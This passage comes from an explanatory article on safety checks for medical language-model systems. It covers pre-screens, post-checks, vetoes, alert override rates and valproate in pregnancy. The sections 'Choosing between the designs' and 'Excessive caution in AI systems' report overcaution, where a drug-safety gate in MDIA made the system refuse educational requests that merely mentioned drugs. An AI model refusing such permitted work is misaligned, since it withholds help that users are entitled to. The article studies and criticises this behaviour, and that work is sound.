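| Medical exam questions | 83.5 | 86.8 | 88.2 |
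| Drugs chosen by doctors in consultations | 14.1 | 20.2 | 40.8 |

DrugGPT's advantage was largest on questions that a person could answer by looking up a drug. The interaction test probably exaggerates this advantage, because Zhou and colleagues confirmed which pairs were safe using the interaction checker on Drugs.com, which is also one of DrugGPT's sources. The test in the last row is closer to what a patient would ask, and fewer than half of the drugs that DrugGPT recommended in it matched the doctor's choice. As with GAP, a mismatch doesn't mean that the drug was dangerous.

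### Whether models use the facts they receive

A fact in the prompt helps only if the model applies it to the patient. Du, Khan and colleagues tested this in *Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs* (October 2026). They linked American hospital records to PrimeKG, the research graph that stores contraindications as plain edges, and wrote 3,200 yes-or-no questions. Half asked whether a drug was contraindicated for a patient, and the others asked about side effects and mechanisms.

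One question was about an 83-year-old woman in intensive care who was receiving vancomycin, an antibiotic. Her creatinine was 4.3 to 4.4 milligrams per decilitre, a sign of severe kidney impairment, but the prompt did not name the condition. PrimeKG lists kidney disease among six contraindications for vancomycin. To answer "yes", the model had to infer the kidney impairment from the blood test and connect it with the list.

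The researchers gave the language model Qwen3.5-35B four versions of each prompt. The table shows the probability the model assigned to "yes" for vancomycin and the share of all 3,200 questions it answered correctly. Guessing would score 50%.

| Added to the basic record | Probability of "yes" for vancomycin | All questions correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.011 | 50.1 |
| Test results and X-ray findings | 0.026 | 49.8 |
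| The drug's list from PrimeKG | 0.002 | 53.2 |
| Both | 0.651 | 65.1 |

The model needed both the contraindications and information about the patient, which also explains why a list of contraindications does little for a chatbot that has almost no information about the patient. However, the answers are scored against PrimeKG, which doesn't distinguish drugs that a patient must not take from drugs that require caution. For example, doctors do give vancomycin to patients with kidney disease, usually at an adjusted dose.

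Even with both kinds of information, the model was often wrong. Du and colleagues examined 1,199 test questions whose correct answer was "yes". The prompt contained all the necessary facts for 1,195 of them, but the model answered "no" to 442, or 37%. When the prompt contained only the graph facts that decided the answer, instead of the drug's whole list, the model answered "no" to 251, or 21%.

A pre-screen should therefore send the model only the conflict it found, not everything the graph contains about the drug. GAP's warnings, which use a template to state the result of the comparison, come close to this. A model would probably follow such a warning more often than it found the conflict itself in this test, but the 21% is a reason to measure how often it does.

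Shortening the list without regard to the patient makes the model's answers worse. Du and colleagues tested this on 720 simpler questions about whether a drug had a certain relation, such as a side effect. With the list limited to 12 entries, the model recognised 48% of the true relations, compared with 91% with the complete list. It seems to have treated anything missing from the list as false. For side effects, the model did worse with the short list than with no list. A warning that the list might be incomplete helped with only one type of question. GAP's prompts include at most three neighbourhood facts, so a model could also treat facts missing from them as false.

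In another test, the researchers compared a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, with a program that looked up the answer in PrimeKG. They used 114 questions about people in a long-running American study of Alzheimer's disease, and measured how likely each method was to rank a contraindicated case above a safe one, where guessing would score 50%. The lookup scored 95.6% and the model 85.9%. The comparison favours the lookup because PrimeKG also supplied the correct answers. But a pre-screen does this same kind of matching, and using the language model for it in this test only added errors.

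Models can also rely too heavily on the facts they are given. Du and colleagues compared PrimeKG's contraindications with prescriptions from 183,950 hospital admissions. Doctors consistently respected 649 of the contraindications and consistently prescribed against 1,817. Some of the 1,817 may be real risks that doctors accept in very sick patients, but others are clear mistakes. For example, PrimeKG lists fondaparinux as contraindicated in a clotting disorder caused by the drug heparin, although fondaparinux is a standard treatment for that disorder. The model followed both groups of contraindications about equally.

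Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, found the same tendency with far stranger errors. They took questions about clinical trials and replaced the real treatment, in both the question and the evidence, with an invented word, an unrelated drug, an object such as a bowling ball, or a poison. The nine models were often unsure whether the replacement worked when they saw only the question, but once given the altered evidence, they mostly reached the same conclusion as for the real treatment. Even when prompted to be sceptical, no model chose "uncertain" even 13 percentage points more often for the replacements than for the real treatments. The study covers benefits rather than contraindications, and stronger models have since appeared. Still, a graph that wrongly listed losartan as suitable in pregnancy could mislead a model that would otherwise have avoided the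 drug.

General medical text may add little to what a large model learned in training. *Effects of Cross-lingual Evidence in Multilingual Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that retrieved evidence lowered the performance of models with at least 70 billion parameters by 2.4% on average. That study used general medical questions, whereas Du and colleagues' questions depended on one patient's test results and one drug's list of contraindications. Extra text is most likely to help a strong model when it states a conflict between the specific drug and patient, which the software must first find.

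## Checking the model's answer afterwards

A post-check examines the drugs in the model's answer before the patient or doctor sees it. If a pre-screen has removed losartan from the pregnant woman's list of candidates and the model recommends it anyway, a post-check can catch the mistake. It can also check the exact combination of drugs the patient would take, which isn't known during a pre-screen.

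The patient must not see the answer until the check has finished, so a chatbot can't display a recommendation word by word as the model writes it. The software also has to separate the drugs the model recommends from those it only mentions. Having the model return its recommendations as a separate list makes this easier, but the software then has to confirm that the text doesn't recommend a drug missing from that list.

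When the software finds a conflict, it can either reject the drug automatically or pass the conflict to a language model or a pharmacist to decide.

### Letting a language model decide

In SafeRx-Agent, Wang and colleagues leave the decision to a language model. The model first plays several specialists, such as a cardiologist, who each propose drugs for a hospital patient. It then merges the proposals and drops those with little support in the patient's record. Ordinary software looks up every pair of proposed drugs in an interaction table, and every drug-diagnosis pair in the contraindication table made from openFDA labels. The model then reviews any conflicts and decides whether to keep each flagged drug.

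The prompt for this review contains several instructions:

- Prefer to keep a drug that the patient took before this admission, unless the interaction is severe.
- When two drugs interact, prefer to remove the one that has more interactions in general and that the patient needs less.
- Remove a contraindicated drug, unless the patient took it before and the benefit clearly outweighs the risk.
- Remove a drug only when there is a clear safety signal.

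Keeping earlier drugs often makes sense in a hospital, because suddenly stopping a long-term treatment can be dangerous. But the instruction to keep them, like the similar one in PACE-RAG, could leave a pregnant woman on losartan. The tables don't record which contraindications are absolute, so the prompt can't make an exception for them.

The reviewing model also receives little information about the patient. Wang and colleagues' algorithm gives it the whole record, but the prompt they print has only four parts: the proposed drugs, the patient's earlier drugs, the interacting pairs and the contraindicated pairs. The average prompt was 587 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). A model can learn from this prompt that a drug conflicts with kidney disease, but not how well the patient's kidneys work.

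Wang and colleagues tested the system on 1,586 patients from MIMIC-IV. The table shows results before and after the check. Recall here is the share of the drugs the doctors prescribed that the system also proposed.

| Model | Interaction score | Contraindication score | Recall (%) | Drugs per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.534 → 0.282 | 0.0078 → 0.0028 | 38.4 → 31.6 | 8.7 → 6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.910 → 0.798 | 0.0076 → 0.0030 | 55.2 → 51.0 | 15.8 → 14.4 |
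| Qwen3-32B | 0.526 → 0.359 | 0.0044 → 0.0037 | 32.8 → 34.2 | 7.4 → 6.5 |
| The doctors' own prescriptions | 0.301 | 0.0043 | – | 9.2 |

With GPT-5.2, the check cut the interaction score by almost half and the contraindication score by almost two thirds. Both scores were then lower than those for the doctors' prescriptions, though the doctors also prescribed about three more drugs per patient. The check adds only one model call and 1.8 seconds to the 27.7 seconds the system already took.

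The check also removed drugs that patients may have needed. With GPT-5.2, it removed about 2.5 drugs per patient, and doctors had prescribed roughly a quarter of these. Removing the same number at random would have taken away more prescribed drugs, because doctors had prescribed about 45% of the drugs on the original list.

The interaction score fell by 47%, but removing the same number of drugs at random might have lowered it about as much, because a shorter list has fewer pairs that can interact. Going from 8.7 drugs to 6.2 reduces the number of pairs from about 34 to about 16, a fall of about 52%. This comparison is rough because it uses averages, but it gives no sign that GPT-5.2 was good at choosing which interacting drugs to remove. It did better with contraindications, where the score fell by 64% and random removal would have cut it by about 29%.

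Qwen3-32B's recall rose after the check, which can't happen if the check only removes drugs. The prompt lets the model suggest a replacement for a removed drug, so replacements may have entered the final list. The scores before and after the check may also come from separate runs. In either case, the change in Qwen3-32B's scores may not be due to the removals alone.

### What the scores measure

As mentioned earlier, a caption in Wang and colleagues' paper describes these scores as shares of patients, but the formula defines them as shares of drug pairs or drug-diagnosis pairs:

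score = conflicts among the proposed drugs / possible pairs in the doctors' prescription

The score for one patient can't exceed 1, and the published figure is the average over all patients. Because the score is divided by the number of drugs the doctors prescribed, a model can't raise it by adding harmless drugs to its list.

The size of the benefit depends heavily on which definition is used. Under the caption's definition, GPT-5.2's contraindication score would mean that about 12 of the 1,586 patients had a contraindicated drug before the check and about 4 after it. Under the formula, the average number of contraindications for patients with 9 prescribed drugs and 12 diagnoses would fall from about 0.84 to 0.30, or roughly one fewer contraindication for every two patients.

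The formula is almost certainly the right definition. The score of 0.0078 can't be a share of the 1,586 patients, since twelve patients would give 0.0076 and thirteen would give 0.0082.

The check and the scores use the same tables, so the software could flag every conflict that counts against the final list for the reviewing model. GPT-5.2 left about a third of the contraindications and half of the interactions in place. Some of these decisions may have been sensible, but Wang and colleagues did not ask clinicians to judge them. A program that removed drugs until no flags were left would have scored a perfect zero on both measures, whether or not patients were any safer. Pairs missing from the tables count as safe, so the scores can't reveal a danger that the check misses for lack of an entry.

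*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) describes a test in which a language model reviewed the medicines of 277 patients in Britain's National Health Service. A clinician judged each case after seeing the model's output, which probably increased the agreement between them. The model flagged all 206 patients who needed a change, along with 12 of the 71 who did not. But it identified the problems completely correctly for only 121 of the 206.

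According to *MDIA*, the most common failure in that evaluation was applying guidelines without regard to the patient's context. This is a concern for SafeRx-Agent because the reviewing model's main task is to judge that context. Newer models may be better at this, but they would still need more information about the patient than SafeRx-Agent's prompt provides.

### Auditing a prescription in four stages

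Zhu and colleagues built PharmGraph-Auditor, which stores drug facts in both tables and a graph, to check doctors' prescriptions. A pharmacist makes the final decision. The system could check a language model's proposals in the same way.

One of their examples is a 59-year-old woman with breast cancer and tuberculosis. She takes 150 mg of abemaciclib twice a day, along with rifampin, which can weaken its effect. The system checks her prescription in four stages:

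1. A language model divides the audit into small tasks, such as checking the dose of abemaciclib and looking for interactions with rifampin.
2. Ordinary software writes a database query for each task and sends it to the tables or the graph.
3. If a query to the tables returns several rules, the software selects the one that fits the patient best.
4. A language model compares the evidence with the prescription and writes a report. It links each finding to the source text and lists any missing facts about the patient.

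A language model could write the queries too, but it might include a field that doesn't exist. Fixed rules prevent this. The first stage is still a weak point, because the software won't run a query for a task that the model leaves out of its list. A designer could avoid this by having the software run a standard set of tasks for every drug and letting the model add tasks but not remove them.

The third stage uses a rule-selection tree because a common drug can have dozens of dose rules for different illnesses and patients, and a model given them all might apply the wrong one. The software first looks for a rule that matches the patient exactly, such as one for a 65-year-old with a creatinine clearance of 25. If it finds none, it moves up the tree to a more general one, such as a rule for any kidney impairment, and finally to the standard adult dose.

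This fallback can cause the tramadol error described earlier. The 73-year-old man with a clearance of 52 doesn't match the rule for patients with a clearance below 30. If the database also contains a vague rule about any kidney impairment, the software will fall back to it and wrongly reduce his dose. Selecting a single rule can also be unsafe when two apply. A patient who is both very old and has poor kidney function may have one dose limit for age and another for kidney function, and the software should use the lower one.

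The last stage produces the "information gaps" described earlier, but the model can report a gap only if the third stage has passed on the rule that needs the missing fact. If the software treated a missing kidney result as a failure to match, it would fall back to the standard adult dose, and the model would get no indication that the kidney result mattered. It is safer to look for missing facts before selecting a rule.

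### How PharmGraph-Auditor compared with an older system

Zhu and colleagues tested the system on the records and prescriptions of 100 hospital patients. They checked each patient for five kinds of problem: a drug that doesn't treat the patient's illness, a wrong dose, a contraindication, an interaction, and a risk for a special group such as older people. This gave 500 audit points, of which 37 were real problems.

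The researchers compared the system with the hospital's rule-based software, which doctors and pharmacists had maintained for more than 20 years, and with a senior pharmacist working from memory. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

| Reviewer | Real problems found | False alarms | Recall (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PharmGraph-Auditor | 26 of 37 | 9 | 70.3 | 74.3 |
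| Hospital's rule system | 25 of 37 | 23 | 67.6 | 52.1 |
| Pharmacist from memory | 17 of 37 | 0 | 45.9 | 100 |

PharmGraph-Auditor and the older system differed in recall by a single problem, so the test doesn't show that PharmGraph-Auditor finds more problems. Both missed about a third. PharmGraph-Auditor's clearer advantage is that it raised 9 false alarms, compared with 23 for the older system.

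Even that advantage is uncertain because of how Zhu and colleagues decided what counted as a real problem. The same senior pharmacist reviewed the prescriptions again using PharmGraph-Auditor's knowledge base, and this review became the answer key. If a danger was missing from the knowledge base, both the system and the pharmacist could easily miss it. A correct flag from the hospital's software would then count as a false alarm. The pharmacist's perfect precision means only that he or she withdrew no findings in the second review.

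The two systems seem to have found different problems. PharmGraph-Auditor found most of the risks for special groups, while the hospital's older software found none. Zhu and colleagues explain that the relevant facts, such as poor kidney function, are often in doctors' notes or laboratory reports, which the older software could not interpret. Because the totals are almost equal, the older software must have found slightly more of the other problems. A hospital might therefore benefit from running both.

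Many of PharmGraph-Auditor's false alarms concerned drugs with no apparent purpose. Nurses routinely use saline to dissolve drugs and flush intravenous lines, but labels don't list these as medical uses, so the system flagged the saline as a drug that didn't match the patient's illness. An editor could fix this by adding one fact, but every hospital has many such routines.

The researchers also tested which parts of the system mattered. They told Gemini 2.5 Pro to write more than 1,000 prescriptions that each broke a rule in a drug's label.

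| Method | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 95.0 | 79.2 | $0.0225 |
| Model reads the whole label | 76.5 | 57.6 | $0.0250 |
| Model without any drug information | 52.3 | 39.3 | $0.0055 |

Looking up the relevant facts worked better than giving the model the whole label, and it cost slightly less because the model had less to read. The system found 95% of the invented errors but only 70% of the real ones. Each invented error broke a rule stated plainly in the label, while the real errors required the system to find the relevant facts in a hospital patient's record.

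### A veto with a limited number of retries

With a veto, the model cannot keep a flagged drug. *CORE-Acu* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for acupuncture. A language model recommends where to place the needles, and a graph records which points to avoid for certain patients and which not to combine. For example, acupuncturists traditionally avoid Hegu, a point on the hand, in pregnancy. The graph contains more than 1,200 such prohibitions from classical texts and modern guidelines. Some may not describe real dangers, but the same method would work for drugs.

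The software extracts the patient's conditions from the request and the recommendations from the model's answer, then looks for prohibitions that connect them. If it finds none, it releases the answer. If it finds one, it tells the model which rule the answer broke and asks it to change only the conflicting recommendations. If the model's fifth answer still breaks a rule, the software withholds it and asks for human confirmation.

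For the pregnant woman, the software would reject losartan and send the model the reason. The model might then propose ramipril, another blood-pressure drug that can harm a fetus, and the software would reject that too. The model's third proposal might be labetalol, which the software could release with a caution about her bronchitis.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 cases.

| System | Cases that broke a rule |
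|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on acupuncture cases | 4.0% |
| Trained model with veto | 0 |

The software found zero conflicts because of how the test was designed. It releases an answer only if it finds no conflict in the graph, and the researchers used the same graph to count conflicts. They also made sure that the graph covered every relevant term in the test cases. They give a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 0.37% for the true rate, but this accounts only for chance in the selection of cases, not for prohibitions missing from the graph.

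The model's success rate at correcting itself is more informative. The veto rejected 40 answers, and the model repaired all of them within five attempts, so none needed human confirmation. With only 40 cases, the true repair rate could be as low as about 91%. An answer also counted as repaired once the conflict was gone, even if the new points were a poor treatment for the patient.

Models don't always correct themselves so reliably. *Neurosymbolic Alignment for Physiologically-Safe Clinical Language Models* (Abdullah, Cambria and Živković, 2026) tested a small model that had up to three chances to correct answers rejected by a rule checker. The rules covered contraindications and limits on measurements such as potassium levels. On 500 invented cases designed to be risky, 54.6% of answers passed the rules without correction and 83.7% passed with it. The other 16.3% still broke a rule, even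 though the system had applied the same rules during the retries. To block every answer that breaks a rule, the software must therefore withhold any answer that still fails after the last retry.

A block can also fail if a language model decides when to apply it. In *Trust but Verify*, Osama, Amjad and colleagues (2026) wrote 103 multiple-choice questions in which the most plausible answer was a drug that regulators had withdrawn, banned or given a serious warning. One was rofecoxib, a painkiller that left the market in 2004 because it could damage the heart. After a model chose a drug, another copy of the same model read web search results and decided whether the drug was safe. If it decided the drug was unsafe, the first copy could retry up to three times, after which the system refused to recommend anything. This reduced dangerous recommendations by about 53%. A program with a complete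 list of withdrawn drugs could have blocked every one that it recognised in an answer.

The researchers also tried a few questions on commercial chatbots with web search. GPT-5.3 recommended rofecoxib even though its search results showed that the drug had been withdrawn. A model can therefore retrieve the right warning and still recommend the drug, but a few selected examples can't establish how often this happens. The exam format may also have encouraged the chatbot to pick an option.

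### What a veto can't judge

A veto can miss a dangerous drug if the graph lacks the relevant rule, because the model retries only until it recommends a drug with no recorded conflict. Suppose 10% of the model's recommendations are unsafe, the graph contains 80% of the real conflicts, and each retry is as likely to be unsafe as the first attempt. About 2.2% of the released recommendations would then be unsafe. If a reviewing model made the final decision instead, and wrongly kept a third of the dangerous drugs that the software had flagged, about 5% would be unsafe. These numbers are invented, but they show that a veto can leave less than half the risk that a reviewing model would, without removing it entirely.

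Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their graph is incomplete and that a simple veto can fail to account for trade-offs between risks. If the veto also covered relative contraindications, it would block labetalol for the woman with bronchitis. A designer should therefore reserve the veto for absolute contraindications and leave the relative ones to a doctor.

*Coupled Graph--Policy Distillation for Personalized Medication Safety in Older Adults with Multimorbidity* (2026) describes ATLAS, a system that sorts drugs into those to recommend, those to use with caution and those to avoid. The caution group keeps milder warnings in the plan. A drug that appears in more than one group gets the strictest grade, so a recommendation can't override a reason to avoid it. ATLAS also checks each alternative drug against the revised groups, and releases the plan only when it finds no unresolved conflicts.

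### Training the model with safety penalties

A developer can also use a knowledge graph to train the model to avoid dangerous recommendations. Abdullah and colleagues did this with a model of 7 billion parameters. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and a separate neural network scored them using a graph of 847,392 medical entities. Answers scored lower if they contained a dangerous drug combination or conflicted with the patient's condition. The model then learned to prefer higher-scoring answers, and the researchers repeated the process five times. On the 500 invented test cases, 90.8% of the model's answers met the safety threshold, compared with 69.5% after similar training on human preferences. About 20 of the remaining answers had moderate or severe problems. The network that scored the test had also guided the training, but a separate rule checker still passed 86.4% of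 the answers. The trained model no longer consults the graph when it answers, so nothing would block the answer if it recommended losartan to a pregnant woman. If the graph changes, the developer has to repeat the training. Abdullah and colleagues therefore recommend adding a check on the finished answer.

### Choosing between the designs

Any of these checks can do harm if it runs on the wrong kind of question. *MDIA* reports that running its drug check on every type of task lowered the system's score on a medical benchmark by 13.8 percentage points in a 50-case test. The model had started refusing educational requests that merely mentioned drugs. The developers then limited the check to documents that tell a patient or clinician what to use, such as translated prescriptions and discharge instructions. A post-check on a chatbot needs a similar limit, or it might block an explanation of why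 losartan is dangerous in pregnancy.

A designer can combine a pre-screen with a post-check. The pre-screen removes contraindicated drugs from the model's options, and the post-check vetoes any that the model names anyway. Both can use the same rules, so the second check adds little work, but it will then miss any danger that the first missed because of a gap in the graph.

The table compares the designs. They all miss a conflict if the graph lacks the rule or the system lacks the relevant fact about the patient, so the last row lists only what else each can miss.

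| | Pre-screen that removes drugs | Post-check with model review | Post-check with veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | The list of candidates contains no drug with a recorded contraindication for the patient | None for a single patient | No released answer proposes a drug with a recorded conflict, if the software recognises every drug in it |
| Cost | A quick lookup, and the loss of any needed drug that the software wrongly removes | One more call to a model, and the loss of any needed drug that the model wrongly removes | Further calls to the model after each rejection, and no answer if every attempt fails |
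| What else it can miss | Drugs that the model names from outside the list, and interactions between drugs it has yet to choose | Dangerous drugs that the model decides to keep | Drugs that the software fails to find in the text, and cases where the benefit justifies the risk |

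## False alarms, overrides and needed drugs withheld

Most of the drugs that a language model suggests are acceptable for the patient, so even an accurate check can flag more safe drugs than dangerous ones. Suppose a model makes 1,000 suggestions, of which 20 are contraindicated. If the check flags 90% of the contraindicated drugs (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of the 980 acceptable ones (its specificity), it flags 18 drugs correctly and 49 wrongly. Only 27% of its 67 flags are then correct.

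If p is the share of suggestions that are contraindicated, s the sensitivity and t the specificity, the share of flags that are right is

sp / (sp + (1 − t)(1 − p))

The table shows what happens when one number in the example changes.

| Change | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Sensitivity of 100% | 20 | 49 | 29% |
| Specificity of 99% | 18 | 9.8 | 65% |
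| 100 contraindicated suggestions instead of 20 | 90 | 45 | 67% |

Raising specificity from 95% to 99% more than doubles the share of alarms that are correct, while catching every dangerous drug barely changes it. Even 95% is optimistic for some checks, since the trained guard models in MedGuardBench wrongly flagged 7% to 17% of safe invented prescriptions. PharmGraph-Auditor reached a precision of 74%, but in a test where 7% of the audit points were real problems, rather than 2%.

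The chance of a false alarm also rises with the number of drugs a patient takes. If each acceptable drug has a 5% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, a patient with nine acceptable drugs has a 37% chance of at least one.

Let H be the average harm from taking a contraindicated drug and L the average harm from losing an acceptable one. Blocking all 67 drugs does more good than harm if 18H is greater than 49L, so H has to be more than about 2.7 times L. This condition is easy to meet when another drug works just as well, but much harder when the blocked drug is the only one that controls a patient's illness.

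A hospital doctor who sees a false alarm can override it, but if a pre-screen removes the drug before the model or a doctor sees it, nobody can override the mistake, and the patient may not get the drug.

### What hospitals have learned from drug alerts

Doctors override most drug alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of interaction alerts and estimated an average override rate of 79.8%. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

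A high override rate can be a sign of good judgement. In the invented example, a doctor who made no mistakes would override the 49 false alarms and accept the other 18 flags, for an override rate of 73%. A doctor who overrode 73% of the flags at random would stop only about 5 of the 18 dangerous drugs. To tell these doctors apart, researchers have to read patients' records and judge each override.

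*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) collected 23 studies of overrides, many of which judged whether the overrides were appropriate. The table gives the lowest and highest rates, in percent, for several types of alert.

| Alert about | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interactions | 56–96 | 0–95 |
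| Allergies | 46–95 | 63–100 |
| Doses | 82–97 | 44–89 |
| Kidney function | 74–97 | 12–88 |
| Another disease | 47 | – |
| Pregnancy | 90 | – |

The ranges are wide partly because each research team wrote its own criteria for an appropriate override. Some teams counted an override as appropriate if the doctor promised to monitor the patient, which is a common reason for overriding an interaction alert.

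The last two rows matter most for contraindications, but they are weak evidence. Both come from a single American study from 2004 and 2005 that did not report whether the overrides were appropriate, and the overall override rate that Poly and colleagues give for that study conflicts with its own abstract. A high override rate for pregnancy alerts would fit the false alarms that helped end the Colorado pregnancy trial. However, AHRQ PSNet's *Impact of implementing alerts about medication black-box warnings in electronic health records* (2017) summarises another study, which found that warnings about drugs contraindicated in pregnancy were effective.

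Doctors also override warnings they should follow. In one outpatient study in the review, they overrode 78% of kidney alerts, and reviewers judged only 12% of those overrides appropriate.

Even doctors who dismiss many alerts are often right to do so. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined interaction alerts in primary care practices that had already screened out many unimportant ones. The researchers reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates. They judged 68.2% of the 496 overrides appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to dangers such as a sharp fall in blood pressure.

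Many false alarms come from a few crude rules. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, counted 4.4 million alerts in two Saudi hospitals over two and a half years, of which doctors overrode 95.2%. Almost 80% of the alerts concerned duplicate drugs, and a doctor who combined tablets of different strengths to make up one dose of warfarin could trigger several of these. For inpatients, the software raised more than three alerts per drug ordered.

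The Saudi system asked doctors to explain each override, but the explanations were of little use. Doctors selected no reason for 37.7% of the overridden alerts. They typed a reason 13,461 times, and about two thirds of these entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC". Two pharmacists reviewed 307 overrides and found 79% appropriate. But for new drug allergies, they found only 16 of 37 appropriate, so doctors were also dismissing serious warnings.

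Rules for whole classes of drugs have caused similar problems with allergies. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, studied 101,492 allergy alerts from one American medical centre in 2023. Doctors overrode 98.9% of them. The prescribed drug definitely matched the recorded allergy in only 9.7% of the alerts. The rest concerned a different drug, which may be related to the recorded one but harmless for the patient. A knowledge graph that extends every allergy to all members of a drug family would produce the same excess of alerts.

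Doctors who see too many irrelevant alerts may stop reading them, which researchers call alert fatigue. The idea is plausible but hard to test because, as Ray and Wilson (2026) point out, its criteria are poorly defined. A doctor who dismisses an alert may be tired of alerts or may have a good reason to override it.

Alerts can still be useful. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Digital systems in general practice could reduce medication errors* (2026) reports on a review of 74 randomised trials of digital tools, most often decision support. Measures of safe prescribing were 46% more likely to improve with the tools than without them. Better prescribing should lead to fewer injuries, but researchers have rarely checked. Only five of the 44 studies in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review looked at what happened to patients, and *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician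 outcomes* describes the benefit to patients as unproven.

### Sorting alerts by severity

Many hospitals have tried to reduce distracting alerts by sorting them into tiers, for example by interrupting the doctor only for severe dangers and showing milder ones as a note that doesn't interrupt. Across 50,788 interaction alerts from primary care and hospitals, doctors were more likely to accept an alert the more severe it was (odds ratio 1.74). In another hospital, acceptance rose after staff sorted the alerts into tiers. A redesign elsewhere made doctors about four times as likely to accept an alert when prescribing, but tiers were only one of several changes.

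A severity grade does not help much if the software knows too little about the patient. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* studied only alerts that a hospital's system classed as "very severe", and doctors still overrode 88.2% of the 38,409 alerts. Almost half of the alerts were for combining two types of drug that prevent blood clots. The software looked for interactions over too long a period, so it could flag drugs that a patient took one after the other. It also ignored relevant test results, such as heart-rhythm measurements that show whether a drug combination is dangerous for the patient.

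The grades also vary with the database a hospital uses. For a check on a language model, tiering should therefore come after giving the software the patient's facts. Once it has the week of pregnancy or the kidney result, many cautions disappear because the rule doesn't apply to that patient.

### When a pregnant woman needs the drug

A contraindication edge records the danger of taking a drug but not the danger of going without it. Untreated severe high blood pressure can cause a stroke in a pregnant woman. A check that treated every warning as a ban could leave the woman with chronic bronchitis only methyldopa, out of the three drugs that NICE suggests. If she also had active liver disease, which is a contraindication for methyldopa, the check would rule out all three.

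Valproate may pose serious risks in pregnancy whether a woman continues or stops taking it. Doctors use it for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, and sometimes to prevent migraine. About 10% of babies exposed to it in the womb have a major birth defect, compared with 2–4% of all babies, and 30–40% may have problems with learning or development. But a woman with epilepsy who stops taking valproate may have seizures that injure or kill her and the fetus, and stopping suddenly can cause a seizure that doesn't end without treatment. For some patients, no other drug controls their seizures.

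Stopping valproate also helps less later in pregnancy. The structure that becomes the baby's brain and spinal cord closes by about week 6, when many women have only just learned that they are pregnant. Stopping in week 10 is too late to prevent a defect such as spina bifida, but it may still reduce the harm to the baby's developing brain.

American labels contraindicate valproate for preventing migraine in pregnancy, because migraine is rarely dangerous and other treatments exist. For epilepsy and bipolar disorder, they advise against using it in pregnancy unless other drugs have failed or are unacceptable for the patient. The FDA formerly put valproate in pregnancy category X for migraine and D for epilepsy.

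A graph that contains (valproate, contraindicated in, pregnancy) rules out the drug for all these women, and a graph without that triple allows it for all of them. Changing the threshold for a warning can't fix this, because the triple doesn't include the facts that distinguish one case from another. A pregnancy-category letter has a similar weakness. AHRQ PSNet's *Sick and Pregnant* notes that oral contraceptives were in category X, although the evidence suggested that they were less harmful to a fetus than the letter implied.

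The table shows what a check could return for four pregnant women instead.

| Patient | Result for valproate |
|---|---|
| Wants a drug to prevent migraine | Ruled out |
| Has epilepsy and hasn't tried other suitable drugs | Do not start; a specialist should choose another drug |
| Takes valproate for epilepsy and has just learned she is pregnant | Do not stop without advice; see a specialist urgently |
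| Takes valproate for epilepsy after other drugs have failed | A specialist may continue it at the lowest dose that works |

To return these results, the software needs three facts that a plain contraindication edge doesn't contain: the illness the drug treats, whether the patient already takes it, and which alternatives she has tried. The rule also needs a field for the danger of stopping the drug. An editor can add all four fields to a rule node, much as the losartan rules store the stage of pregnancy.

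The final choice between continuing and stopping valproate depends on how often the woman has seizures, how she responded to other drugs and what risks she is willing to accept, so even a detailed rule can't settle it. The check can help the specialist decide by listing the dose, the week of pregnancy, the source of the warning and any alternatives that pass the other rules. For a patient, the most important part of the message is what to do immediately. If a chatbot tells her only that valproate is contraindicated, she may stop taking it before anyone has prescribed a replacement.

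### Excessive caution in AI systems

Too much caution can also stop a system from answering harmless questions. *MDIA*, published in May 2026, reports that the benchmark score fell by 13.8 points when the developers ran the system's drug safety gate on every type of task. The system also needed an explicit exception for requests such as one for help preparing to talk to a colleague who thinks vaccines cause autism.

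The size of that drop is uncertain because the test had only 50 cases, which gives the score a standard error of about 7 points. A different change to the system raised the score by 3.4 points on 50 cases but lowered it by 2.5 points on the full set of 525. The 13.8-point drop is larger and has an obvious cause, the extra refusals, so the gate probably made the answers worse.

The developers then adopted a narrower gate, which still covers requests such as translating a leaflet that recommends loperamide, a diarrhoea drug, to a patient with a fever. It added 2.2 points on the full set and 5.0 points on requests designed to trip the system up. The 2.2-point gain is about as large as the standard error of the full score, so the evidence that the narrower gate helps is weaker than the evidence against the broad one. The developers work for the company that sells the platform, and the benchmark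 measures the quality of answers rather than harm to patients.

In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI released in August 2025, flagged every patient with a problem but often gave the wrong advice. The model received each patient's coded records, without doctors' written notes or a drug reference. The table breaks down the clinician's review of the 277 patients.

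| Result | Patients |
|---|---|
| Had a problem that needed action | 206 |
| – flagged by the model | 206 |
| – all problems identified correctly | 121 |
| – correct action proposed as well | 71 |
| Had no such problem | 71 |
| – left unflagged by the model | 59 |

The model's output was fully correct for 130 patients (46.9%), including the 59 for whom it correctly proposed no action. Among the 206 who needed action, it was fully correct for only 71, or 34%.

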